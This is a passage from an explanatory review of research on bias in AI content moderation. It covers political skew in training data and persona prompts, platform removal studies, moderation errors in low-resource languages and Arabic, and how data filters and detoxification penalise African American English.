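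Right-leaning text is outnumbered in pretraining data but hardly scarce. Dolma 3 contains about four terabytes of data, so a 2% share probably amounts to tens of gigabytes. If the number of examples matters more than the percentage, models have plenty of right-leaning text to learn from. Scarcity is more likely in post-training, where only 523 of the 144,927 sampled conversations leaned right.

The two sides also wrote about different topics. Left-leaning documents gave more space to minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones to taxation, gun laws, Christianity and abortion law. A model may therefore have been trained on many conservative arguments about taxes but few about housing, a gap that the overall percentage of right-leaning documents would not show.

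Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in the documents with those in the models' answers. They asked each model about 239 policy statements from European voting guides, rewording and repeating each one to collect 2,160 answers. They grouped the answers into eight issues, such as migration and social welfare, and measured how far the training documents supported or opposed the same positions. The correlation between the data and the answers averaged 0.88. It was statistically significant for every model except Pythia, where it was 0.66.

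This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each correlation rests on eight points, and if both the documents and the answers lean left on most issues, a high correlation is almost inevitable. The four pretraining collections are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's answers would probably match another model's training data nearly as well as its own. The researchers call the link an association, not proof that changing the data would change the model. A model that favours higher welfare spending also will not necessarily flag posts that oppose it.

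### Models told to take a side

In other experiments, researchers leave the training data unchanged and tell a model whom to imitate. For *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six models answer the Political Compass test in the role of each of 200,000 personas, which are short descriptions of invented people. They selected the personas that produced the most extreme positions, then had the models play those roles while judging whether texts or memes were hateful.

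Adding a persona hardly changed the overall accuracy of the three text models. Qwen2.5-32B was right 80.8% of the time without a persona and 81.3% with one. But personas did change the mix of errors, which a platform that tracked only accuracy would not notice. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 36.7% of the texts with libertarian-left personas and 31.5% with authoritarian-right ones. The published precision and recall figures imply a false positive rate of about 24% and a miss rate of about 17% with the libertarian-left personas, compared with about 20% and 26% with the authoritarian-right ones.

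Civelli and colleagues also used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all labelled as hateful. The table shows the share that two of the models detected.

| Target of the attack | Llama 8B, left persona | Llama 8B, right persona | Llama 70B, left persona | Llama 70B, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Communists | 65.0% | 43.0% | 68.8% | 55.0% |
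| Democrats | 54.8% | 41.5% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Republicans | 51.2% | 40.6% | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Conservatives | 56.2% | 42.0% | 53.9% | 61.6% |

The smaller model caught more attacks when given a left-wing persona, whoever the target was. The larger one and Qwen2.5-32B caught more attacks on the side their persona belonged to. Because every post in this test counted as hateful, the results can't show how often the models wrongly flagged posts that weren't hateful.

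Comparing personas shows how far a prompt can push a model, but not which way the model leans by default. The model's training is the same under every persona, so the differences between the columns come from the prompt. The researchers also chose extreme personas to make any effect easier to see, whereas a platform would normally give the model its written policy. Llama 70B can be prompted to protect either side at the other's expense, but without a persona it could behave like the left persona, the right persona or neither. The practical risk is that whoever writes the prompt could skew decisions, without lowering accuracy, by adding a few sentences about the moderator's outlook.

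Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, compared personas with a default condition on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. Without a persona, the larger models scored on the libertarian left of the Political Compass. The smallest scored near the centre, but only because its answers had no consistent direction. The test is also easy to distort. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 4.36 on the social scale and appears authoritarian regardless of what the statements are. The researchers therefore averaged the results over 300 combinations of wording, language and answer format.

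Personas changed the models' scores on this test substantially. Gemma 3 12B went from −2.73 on the economic scale to 6.94 as a free-market advocate and −7.42 as a Marxist. The researchers then had the models judge 13,320 texts, half of them hateful, about ten target groups. When either the persona's ideology or its wording changed, the average probability of "hate" varied with a standard deviation of at most 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

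Debevc and colleagues call this modest compared with the effect of the target group. Without a persona, the average AUC ranged from 0.57 for texts about women to 0.69 for texts about LGBTQ+ people. But AUC does not depend on a decision threshold, and a shift of 0.13 in the average probability could push many borderline posts over such a threshold. The breakdown by target group covers only the condition without a persona, so it does not show whether a conservative persona would treat texts about Christians differently from texts about Muslims.

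### Who reports losing posts

Laboratory tests do not show what happens to people on platforms. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) surveyed social media users about content and accounts that platforms had removed for reasons the users disagreed with. The study analysed 909 responses statistically and 207 in more depth. Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported removals more often than others.

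The groups lost different kinds of content. Conservatives reported losing posts that platforms had treated as offensive, as misinformation (often about Covid) or as hate speech. Transgender users lost posts about transgender or queer life, criticism of dominant groups such as men or white people, and images that platforms classed as adult even though they followed the rules. Black users often lost posts about racism and racial justice. Haimson and colleagues conclude that platforms often followed their own rules when they removed conservatives' content, while many removals of transgender and Black users' content were mistakes or fell into grey areas.

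The conclusion about who was treated wrongly is open to doubt. Respondents may remember or describe their own posts favourably, and the researchers had to judge many removals from those descriptions. The researchers also say that they take a social justice perspective and prioritise the concerns of oppressed people. A conservative critic could reply that the dispute is about which posts should count as misinformation or hate speech. The survey does not separate the decisions of classifiers from those of human moderators.

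### YouTube comments before and after controls

For *Bias Misperceived* (2019), Jiang, Robertson and Wilson collected 84,068 comments on 258 political YouTube videos in January 2018 and checked in June which had disappeared, instead of relying on users' memories. They classified each video's politics by measuring whether registered Democrats or Republicans on Twitter more often shared the website linked to its channel.

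Comments disappeared more often under right-leaning videos (4.20%) than under left-leaning ones (2.35%). But comments under right-leaning videos also contained more swear words and slurs, and the videos themselves had more dislikes and were more likely to contain false claims.

The researchers used these differences to estimate each comment's propensity score, the probability that it came from a right-leaning video. They then matched each comment with the two comments from the other side that had the closest scores, and compared how often the matched comments disappeared.

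| Comments under | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning videos | 2.35% | 2.51% |
| Right-leaning videos | 4.20% | 2.52% |
| Centrist channels | 2.14% | 2.36% |
| Ideologically extreme channels | 3.65% | 3.57% |
| True videos | 1.92% | 1.17% |
| False videos | 3.42% | 3.32% |

The partisan gap disappeared, but the gaps for extreme channels and false videos remained. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support claims of bias against conservatives.

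The researchers in this study could not tell whether YouTube, the video's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. They knew each video's political leaning but not the commenter's, and liberals also argue under conservative videos. All the videos came from fact-checking articles, so they are not typical of political YouTube. When the researchers left out videos near the political centre, the result pointed to bias against the left at some cut-offs and against the right at others.

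In *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020) use the same data to distinguish two standards of fairness. Independence requires the same removal rate for comments on both sides. Separation requires this only among comments that are alike in ways that justify removal, such as hate speech. YouTube met the second standard but not the first. However, the reliability of separation, in this form, depends on which justifications researchers include and how well they measure them.

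### One gap, two explanations

Critics of the platforms can argue that the control variables are themselves biased. If fact-checkers are harder on conservatives, comparing only videos with the same rating hides the harm. Dislikes can be biased too, because political opponents can dislike and report a video in large numbers. A list of swear words is also a flawed control, because it doesn't distinguish insults from quotations. Annotators' politics also affect what they judge offensive, so a classifier trained on their labels may apply one side's standard to everybody.

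A statistical control can hide bias against a political viewpoint. Suppose each political side publishes 1,000 posts, and a platform removes 30% of those that fact-checkers mark as false and 2% of the rest.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Posts marked false | 100 | 200 |
| Removed after a false rating | 30 | 60 |
| Removed from the rest | 18 | 16 |
| **Share of all posts removed** | **4.8%** | **7.6%** |

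Among posts with the same rating, the platform removes the same share from the left and the right. But if 100 of the 200 ratings against the right were mistaken, it has removed 46 of the right's 900 true posts, or 5.1%, compared with 2% of the left's true posts.

Jiang and colleagues tested a similar possibility. When they assumed fact-checkers were highly biased against conservatives, and counted right-leaning videos rated "half true" or "mostly true" as true, a gap against the right reappeared, but it did not reappear under a milder assumption.

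Defenders of the platforms can accept every figure in the table and explain it differently. If all 200 ratings were correct, the platform has removed 2% of each side's true posts, and its overall removal rates differ only because one side published more falsehoods. To lower the right's removal rate to the left's 4.8%, it would have to apply different rules to the two sides, removing only 16% of the right's false posts but still 30% of the left's. The base-rate identity leads to the same conclusion for false positive rates.

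Evidence suggests that the two sides did behave differently. Haimson and colleagues cite a study in which Republicans had shared 72% of the tweets that carried warning labels and Democrats 11%. Twitter chose those labels, so that study is open to the critics' objection. Mosleh and colleagues (2024) addressed this objection in *Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions* by using judges from outside Twitter. They studied politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election and found that Twitter later suspended Trump supporters more often than Biden supporters. Trump supporters had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites. This remained true when politically balanced panels of ordinary people judged the sites' quality, and even when the panels were entirely Republican.

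That makes biased fact-checkers an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. A neutral rule against low-quality news would have led to unequal suspensions. But the study compares suspensions with sharing habits and does not check whether each suspension was correct, so it does not establish that Twitter applied such a rule neutrally. A panel's rating of a news site also does not settle whether a particular post about immigration or gender is hateful, the question on which the two sides disagree most about the rule itself.

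Political viewpoints differ from dialects because a viewpoint is part of a post's meaning. Translating a harmless post from African American English into standard English can preserve its meaning, so a classifier has no good reason to treat the two versions differently. But if a platform banned all calls to deport immigrants, the ban would mostly affect one political side, however accurately a classifier enforced it. Critics could fairly call the policy biased, but better training data would not change the policy.

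### Evidence that could separate them

Researchers would need the removed posts, the rule each one supposedly broke, the classifier's score, and a record of whether software, a moderator or a user made the decision. Jiang and colleagues recommend that platforms preserve removed content for this reason. A random sample of posts that stayed up is just as important, because without it nobody can calculate a false positive rate or a base rate for either side. Posters' own statements of their politics would be better than guesses based on the videos they watch.

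People with different politics could then judge each post against the written rule, without seeing who wrote it or what the platform decided. In the invented example, the explanation for the gap depends on how they judge the 100 posts with disputed ratings. If conservative and liberal judges agree that those posts are false, a difference in behaviour explains the gap. If they agree that the posts are true, the fact-checkers were biased. If they split along party lines, they disagree about the facts or the rule, and nobody can calculate an error rate until someone decides which standard applies.

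Comparing posts that score just above the threshold would provide a further check. If 70% of the left's borderline posts break the rule but only 55% of the right's do, the classifier is flagging the right's posts on weaker evidence, regardless of how often each side breaks the rule overall.

Researchers could test the classifier without any information about users' behaviour by writing hundreds of posts about Democrats, swapping in "Republicans", and comparing the scores of each matched pair. To find out whether a scarcity of right-leaning text causes any difference, they would have to retrain the model several times, raising the share of such text from zero to half while keeping the labelled examples the same, and count how many harmless conservative posts each version flags.

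## Languages with little training data

Most of the evidence so far concerns English. According to Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025), about 16% of the world's people speak English, yet it accounts for roughly 64% of websites. Researchers call a language low-resource if it has too little good data to train reliable models, however many people speak it. Tamil has about 80 million speakers and the Arabic dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia have about 100 million, but all of them count as low-resource.

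### One shortage, two errors

Suppose a language has 100 terms that people use in abuse, and each is harmless half the time. A developer collects 50 posts, each containing one of these terms at random. On average, 61 of the terms will not appear at all, 17 will appear only in harmful posts, 17 only in harmless ones, and five in both. A classifier that judges by these words alone will flag harmless posts containing any of the 17 terms that appeared only in harmful posts. It will also miss abuse that uses any of the 78 terms that were absent or appeared only in harmless posts. With 5,000 posts, practically every term would appear in both kinds, and a model could start to learn which surrounding words distinguish abuse from harmless use.

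*Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) gives examples of both errors, drawing on interviews with 22 specialists in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic, Quechua and related languages. A specialist from Meta pointed out that "Allahu Akbar" ("God is great") appears in Western media mostly in stories about terrorism. Models trained on those stories learn to associate the phrase with terrorism, although Arabic speakers use it to express everyday joy and sorrow. Around Kenya's 2007 election, people used the Swahili word "madoadoa" ("spots") to spread hatred. By the 2022 election they had switched to words from a popular song, "Sipangwi" ("I am not told what to do"), which a classifier trained on the older posts would not have learned to flag.

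Grammar can make the shortage worse. Tamil, Swahili and Quechua build long words by attaching several parts to a root, so one root can have thousands of forms, most of them rare even in a large collection. Software often reduces words to their roots before training. A Tamil researcher described a tool that turns a word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, into a root meaning "sprout", which the model then ignores. A Quechua linguist got significantly better results without extra posts by splitting words according to grammar instead of letter frequency.

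Large platforms already hold plenty of posts in many of these languages, but they have too few labels from people who understand the languages. Several specialists blamed companies for spending little on such labels in less profitable markets and for restricting outside researchers' access to the posts.

### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to 11 days of fighting between Israel and Hamas. Civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian posts and leaving antisemitism and incitement online. The Oversight Board called for an independent review, and Meta commissioned one from the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which published its findings in September 2022.

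BSR found that Meta wrongly removed content and left violations online in both Arabic and Hebrew. Meta wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic, and its systems detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate before anyone reported them. It more often left violations online in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and moderators in the weeks before the crisis.

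Meta had classifiers for Arabic, but BSR judged that they were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Palestinian Arabic is less common, and the training labels came from human reviewers, some of whom probably misunderstood it. According to the Middle East Institute, language tools also tend to be trained on Modern Standard Arabic, the written form that journalists and politicians use, which differs considerably from the spoken dialects. A large Arabic dataset can therefore contain very little of the dialect that Palestinians use when they write to each other.

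Some of the difference came from Meta's rules. The company bans praise of organisations on its list of terrorist groups, partly to comply with US law, and makes no exception for Hamas's role as the government of Gaza. Palestinians were therefore more likely to break the rule, and the penalties were unusually steep. An employee of an outsourcing firm also mistakenly added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags after copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, from search results.

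BSR found no intentional bias, but concluded that Meta's policies and practices had unintentionally affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. It could not measure the size of the disparity because nobody knew how much content in Arabic or Hebrew broke the rules. Wrongful removals per user also depend on how much people post. If one group posts twice as much about a conflict, it will lose twice as many harmless posts per user even when the false positive rate is the same for both groups.

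### The 77% figure

An earlier figure comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (MPR News, 2021) reports that, according to one document, moderators wrongly flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. *Facebook's Arabic language gaps leading to content suppression* (Middle East Eye) also attributes the errors to human reviewers. Most worked in Morocco, and many had falsely claimed to understand all of Arabic's roughly 30 dialects. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) instead attributes the figure to Facebook's algorithms. Human error is the more likely explanation, because the 2021 reports drew directly on the documents.

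The figure plausibly means that 77% of the posts flagged as terrorist in some sample were harmless, a precision of 23%. It can hardly mean that Facebook flagged 77% of all harmless Arabic posts as terrorism, since little would have remained on the site. If such decisions became training labels for classifiers, the "terrorist" examples would include more than three harmless posts for every real one.

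The documents also describe the opposite error, in which hate speech goes undetected. Facebook had no collection of slurs and hate terms used in Afghanistan from which to build filters. In India, it failed to flag anti-Muslim hate speech because it lacked moderators and filters that could handle Hindi and Bengali.

### What Meta changed

Meta initially agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four more, promised to study six and declined one, according to *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* (Sissons, 2022). In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 as fully implemented, including four that it says it was already following when BSR reported.

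In November 2024, Meta made the change most relevant to Arabic, launching a system that detects a post's dialect and gives priority to moderators likely to understand it. Meta expects fewer errors as a result, but its update contains no error rates from before or after the launch and does not mention the Hebrew classifier. Citing limited resources, Meta dropped a proposal to track how much hate speech targets particular groups. Without that information, it will be hard to tell whether its systems miss more hate speech against some groups, such as Jews or Arabs, than against others.

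### Moderators from the wrong country

Other companies often have the same difficulties with dialect as Meta. Elswah and colleagues, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights organisation, interviewed moderators, company staff and users about content in Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. Tunisian moderators had to judge posts from the Gulf, and Kenyans handled most Swahili posts, including those from Tanzania. Some moderators of Tamil posts saw only an English machine translation and did not know what the original language was.

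Moderators reported having to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. Over seven working hours, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds for each. A moderator with half a minute to judge an item in an unfamiliar dialect is likely to rely on the few words they recognise, which is the same mistake a poorly trained classifier makes.

Quechua speakers instead described too little moderation. Former moderators said they left harmful posts online because the policies, translated from English into Spanish, had no equivalent for the Quechua terms. Some users posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because Quechua posts often went unmoderated.

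The researchers also surveyed 562 frequent social media users. The share who said a platform had removed or restricted their content was 58% for Tamil, 42% for Quechua, 41% for Maghrebi Arabic and 22% for Kiswahili. The survey did not check whether the posts broke the rules, so these figures are not error rates. Kiswahili users often accepted that their posts had broken the rules, while most affected Tamil users thought the platform wanted to silence them. The differences do show that users of low-resource languages do not all face the same level of enforcement.

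JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, instead relies mainly on human moderators, whom it assigns to posts from their own country. Users seem satisfied with the results, but the platform has only three million users, and the researchers doubt that a much larger one could easily do the same.

### Fifteen African languages

Native speakers can supply the labels that platforms lack. For *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), they labelled tweets in 15 African languages as hateful, abusive or neutral. The team could not find enough annotators on the usual crowdsourcing websites, so it recruited and trained its own, with a native speaker in charge of each language.

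The project also showed that keywords can be unreliable. The researchers searched for Hausa tweets using hateful and abusive terms, but most of the tweets in their pilot sample were neutral. One reason is that a word's meaning can vary by region. "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. As in the marker-word example, no single rule for the word could be right in both regions.

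Muhammad and colleagues trained classifiers on these labels. Their best model had an average F1 score of 76 out of 100 when they trained a separate version for each language, and 78 when they trained one version on all 15 languages. Examples from other languages therefore helped slightly on average.

Classifiers differed widely in how well they recognised hate, even with similar numbers of hateful examples. Yorùbá and isiZulu each had about 150 hateful tweets, but the separately trained classifiers scored 7 for hate in Yorùbá and 69 in isiZulu. One possible explanation is that hate in the isiZulu tweets was less varied and so took fewer examples to learn. About 95% of the targets that annotators recorded for hateful isiZulu tweets were ethnic, compared with about 41% for Yorùbá, where hate was also aimed at political and religious groups, among others. Each score comes from a single training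 run, so chance may also have contributed to the difference.

A large language model can partly make up for missing labels. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 53 for hate in Yorùbá after seeing only 20 labelled examples. It averaged about 71 across all languages and categories, compared with 78 for the specialised classifier. Newer models may have closed that gap. Muhammad and colleagues say nobody should use models built on their data to remove posts automatically, because the risk of false positives is too high. They want native or near-native speakers to stay involved in the decisions.

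### Five systems in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues published a test of whether newer systems treat languages more equally. Sabadin and Harding work for Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and Kingston advises it. All three therefore have an interest in their conclusion that existing systems rely too much on wording. They did not test any of Tuteliq's products, and released their code and results.

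The tests used HateCheck's harmless texts that resemble hate speech, in English and ten other languages, and its implicit hate, which contains no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The five systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier trained on several languages, small and large versions of the guard model Qwen3Guard, and the guard model PolyGuard. The Hindi texts were written in Latin letters, as much informal Hindi is online.

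| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed | Hindi: harmless flagged | Hindi: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% | 61% | 4% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 44% | 52% | 58% | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% | 15% | 43% | 50% | 23% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% | 9% | 29% | 63% | 20% | 77% |
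| PolyGuard | 61% | 1% | 69% | 16% | 57% | 40% |

The word list's results show how coverage can determine which error is more common in a language. Across the eleven languages, the list tended to miss less hate where it flagged more harmless texts (a correlation of −0.91). It flagged no harmless Hindi texts because its Hindi words were in the Devanagari script and matched nothing. Judged only by false positives, it would have seemed to treat Hindi speakers best.

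The toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless text ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold held different languages to very different standards.

Sabadin and colleagues also calculated AUCs, which measure how well a classifier distinguishes hate from harmless texts that resemble it, regardless of the threshold chosen. They compared these with the accuracy of individual native-speaking annotators, averaged over hateful and harmless texts. Random guessing would score 0.5 on both measures.

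| | Nine other languages (average) | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native annotators | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The larger guard models did much better than the small one in nine languages, but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi, even though native speakers judged the texts well. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the annotators. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators set a low standard by calling 55% of the harmless look-alikes hateful.

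These results do not prove that scarce training data caused the failures, because none of the eleven languages is low-resource in the strict sense and PolyGuard's training covered both Arabic and Hindi. However, developers of guard models rely heavily on machine translations of English examples, which may contain little informal Arabic or romanised Hindi. Guard models are also designed mainly to judge requests to chatbots, not to find hate speech. Still, the results are a reason for caution about claims of coverage such as Meta's. Qwen3Guard officially supports 119 languages, but official support does not guarantee that a system judges text in a language accurately.

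### Gaps that arise by chance

A comparison of many languages will always produce a best and a worst, even if a system treats them all equally. Suppose the true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages and researchers test 100 cases in each. The standard deviation of each measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100), or three percentage points. The highest and lowest of the ten results differ on average by about 3.1 standard deviations, or 9.2 points. Sabadin and colleagues obtained the same figure by simulation.

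| Cases per language | 2 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 points | 9.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 400 | 1.7 points | 4.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 800 | 1.2 points | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

The bootstrap, a common way to calculate a margin of error, does not solve the problem. It repeatedly resamples the test results and records the gap between the highest and lowest rates each time. That gap can never be negative, so in the simulations the resulting range never included a true gap of zero. When the true gap was 10 points, ranges meant to contain it 95% of the time did so only 64% to 76% of the time.

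Sabadin and colleagues instead recommend shuffling the results among the languages to see how large a gap chance would produce. A classifier tends to get texts made from the same sentence template all right or all wrong, so the researchers shuffled whole templates rather than single texts. For the large Qwen3Guard, the gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, so the disparity is almost certainly real. The gap in harmless texts flagged was 11.2 points, compared with 11.6 expected by chance, which is no evidence of a disparity.

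This check also weakens Sabadin and colleagues' conclusion that Arabic suffers most from both kinds of error in PolyGuard. The classifier flagged 69% of harmless Arabic texts, its highest rate for any language, and missed more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi. But its gap in harmless texts flagged was 12.3 points, and chance alone would produce 12.6. Only its gap in missed hate, 39.3 points against an expected 12.7, is clearly larger than chance would produce.

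Reliable comparisons need far more cases than most languages have. If the usual error rate is 10%, researchers need about 200 independent cases per language for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rate in one language, and about 800 to detect a 15% rate. To check both kinds of error in ten languages, native speakers would have to label about 4,000 texts for the larger difference and 16,000 for the smaller one. Checking each dialect separately would multiply those numbers.

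## How one model's skew reaches later models

Labelling thousands of texts by hand in every language and dialect is expensive, so developers often use existing models to choose pretraining text for new models, label examples and grade the results. If an existing model misjudges a group's language, later models can inherit the error even though their developers never saw the original labels. Researchers have traced this most closely for African American English (AAE).

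### What filters remove before pretraining

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive contains pornography, hate speech and computer code, so developers filter it first. C4, a widely used collection of pages from April 2019, excludes every page that contained any word on a blocklist originally meant to keep obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions.

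*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist, using Blodgett and colleagues' model to guess each page's dialect. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in AAE and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Fewer than a third of a sample of removed pages were mainly sexual, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics. The blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Among the removed pages that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual.

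AAE was scarce in C4 even before the blocklist removed some of it. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted about 447,000 AAE pages without the blocklist, or about one page in 900, and 281,000 with it. AAE's share ranged from 0.007% to 0.18% in the other major collections they examined, except FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages and had a share of 0.0009%.

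These percentages are rough, because the dialect model was trained on tweets and makes many mistakes on web pages. Three AAE speakers read 1,054 of the C4 pages the model had picked out. They found features of AAE in only 45% of pages with scores between 0.5 and 0.6, and in 23% of those with scores above 0.9. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms or contained the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The readers thought that 51% of the C4 pages with AAE features were probably not written by a native speaker. Some of these seemed to be machine-made, and others were advertisements imitating the dialect. The model may also miss AAE in pages that are mostly in standard English, so the true share could be higher or lower.

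AAE makes up a tiny share of Dolma, another of the collections, but the dialect model labels about 3.1 million of its pages as AAE. If only a fifth of them were genuine, a language model would still have about 600,000 to learn from. What those pages contain may matter more than how few there are. At least 12% of the AAE pages in C4 share long phrases with hip-hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to everyday speech.

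Other filters score pages for quality. The one used for GPT-3, an early large language model, favoured pages that resembled books, Wikipedia articles and pages popular on Reddit. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles scored higher if the school was large or in a wealthy, educated or urban area.

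Each of these effects was small. A school's average score was one percentage point higher if local house prices were doubled, or if the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. The subject of an article had a much larger effect, with an opinion piece about the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than one about food. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, so the filter did not select for accuracy. It penalised some communities mainly by giving higher scores to certain subjects and a formal style, without using any information about who the writers were.

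Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity or quality on web pages in AAE and in white-aligned English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the AAE pages. Length may explain some of the gap, because the AAE pages were shorter on average (510 words or word pieces, against 785) and Gururangan and colleagues found that their filter was more likely to keep longer articles. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which suggests that a formal standard does not always put AAE at a disadvantage.

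### Detoxified language models

Detoxification, the removal of abuse from a language model's output, usually relies on a toxicity classifier or on the labels used to train one. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four methods on GPT-2. One retrains the model on harmless comments. The other three either steer it away from toxic words as it writes or generate several answers and keep the least toxic. All four used labels from the forum comments released by Borkan and colleagues, in which comments mentioning gay people were labelled toxic more than three times as often as average.

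The methods reduced toxicity but made the model worse at predicting harmless text, especially text from or about minorities. Under one steering method, perplexity rose to 2.1 times its original level on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and to 4.3 times on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE tweets as on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English. When Xu and colleagues used another method at its strongest setting, perplexity was almost 400 times as high on the AAE tweets.

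Crowdworkers noticed the difference too when they compared the original and detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets. The detoxified models wrote worse continuations for both dialects, but the decline was greater for AAE, where the models tended to change the subject. Xu and colleagues blame biased labels, but they did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels. Another possible cause is that AAE tweets differ more than other tweets do from the forum comments used for detoxification.

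Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, removed toxic text before pretraining instead. They scored C4 for toxicity with Perspective, then trained one language model on all of it and three others on the pages that scored below 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. The strictest limit left 22% of the pages. Filtering made the models worse at predicting every kind of text tested, but more so for AAE than for white-aligned English, and more so for articles about minority ethnic groups than for those about European Americans. The model trained on all of C4 predicted text about actresses and actors almost equally well, but filtering made predictions worse for text about actresses than for text about actors.

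A model that has rarely seen a subject may also be a worse basis for a classifier. When Welbl and colleagues built a toxicity classifier on top of the strictly filtered model, its F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on the original. Filtering out toxic text can therefore make the next classifier worse at recognising toxicity. The researchers did not break the result down by group, so it is unclear whether the new classifier penalised minorities more.

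### One tool at several stages

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the data and to grade their models. In the test below, the models continued the beginnings of tweets. Perspective's figure is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5, and the human figure is the average rating of 100 continuations on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
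|---|---|---|
| Perspective, original model | 72% | 59% |
| Perspective, strictly filtered model | 22% | 14% |
| Human raters, original model | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Human raters, strictly filtered model | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective rated both models' text as toxic more often after AAE tweets. The human raters found no clear difference, since the small gaps in their ratings are within the margin of error. A developer who relied on Perspective alone might then filter the training data more strictly, which would remove still more AAE.

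Perspective also overstated how much toxicity remained after detoxification. After strong detoxification, the raters judged that most of the continuations Perspective scored above 0.75 were harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5.

Many other researchers depended on the same tool, which closes at the end of 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, surveyed 241 papers that use or study it. Eighteen are critiques, and the survey sorts the other 223 by their main use of Perspective:

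| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a classifier to compare with others | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| To filter training data | 29 |

Researchers also used Perspective's scores to label new toxicity datasets, trained classifiers on those labels, and then graded the classifiers against Perspective or against tests it had labelled. Suppose such a test contains 1,000 comments, and Perspective's only errors are 20 harmless comments in African American English (AAE) that it labelled toxic. A classifier that copies all of Perspective's labels scores 100%, while one that labels every comment correctly scores 98%, so a developer who goes by the score will choose the classifier that penalises AAE.

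A test can also miss a classifier's errors if the same classifier selects the test data. Xu and colleagues used Perspective to decide which tweets were harmless enough for their comparison. Any harmless AAE tweet that Perspective wrongly flagged was left out, so their results may omit some of the writing that detoxification harms most.

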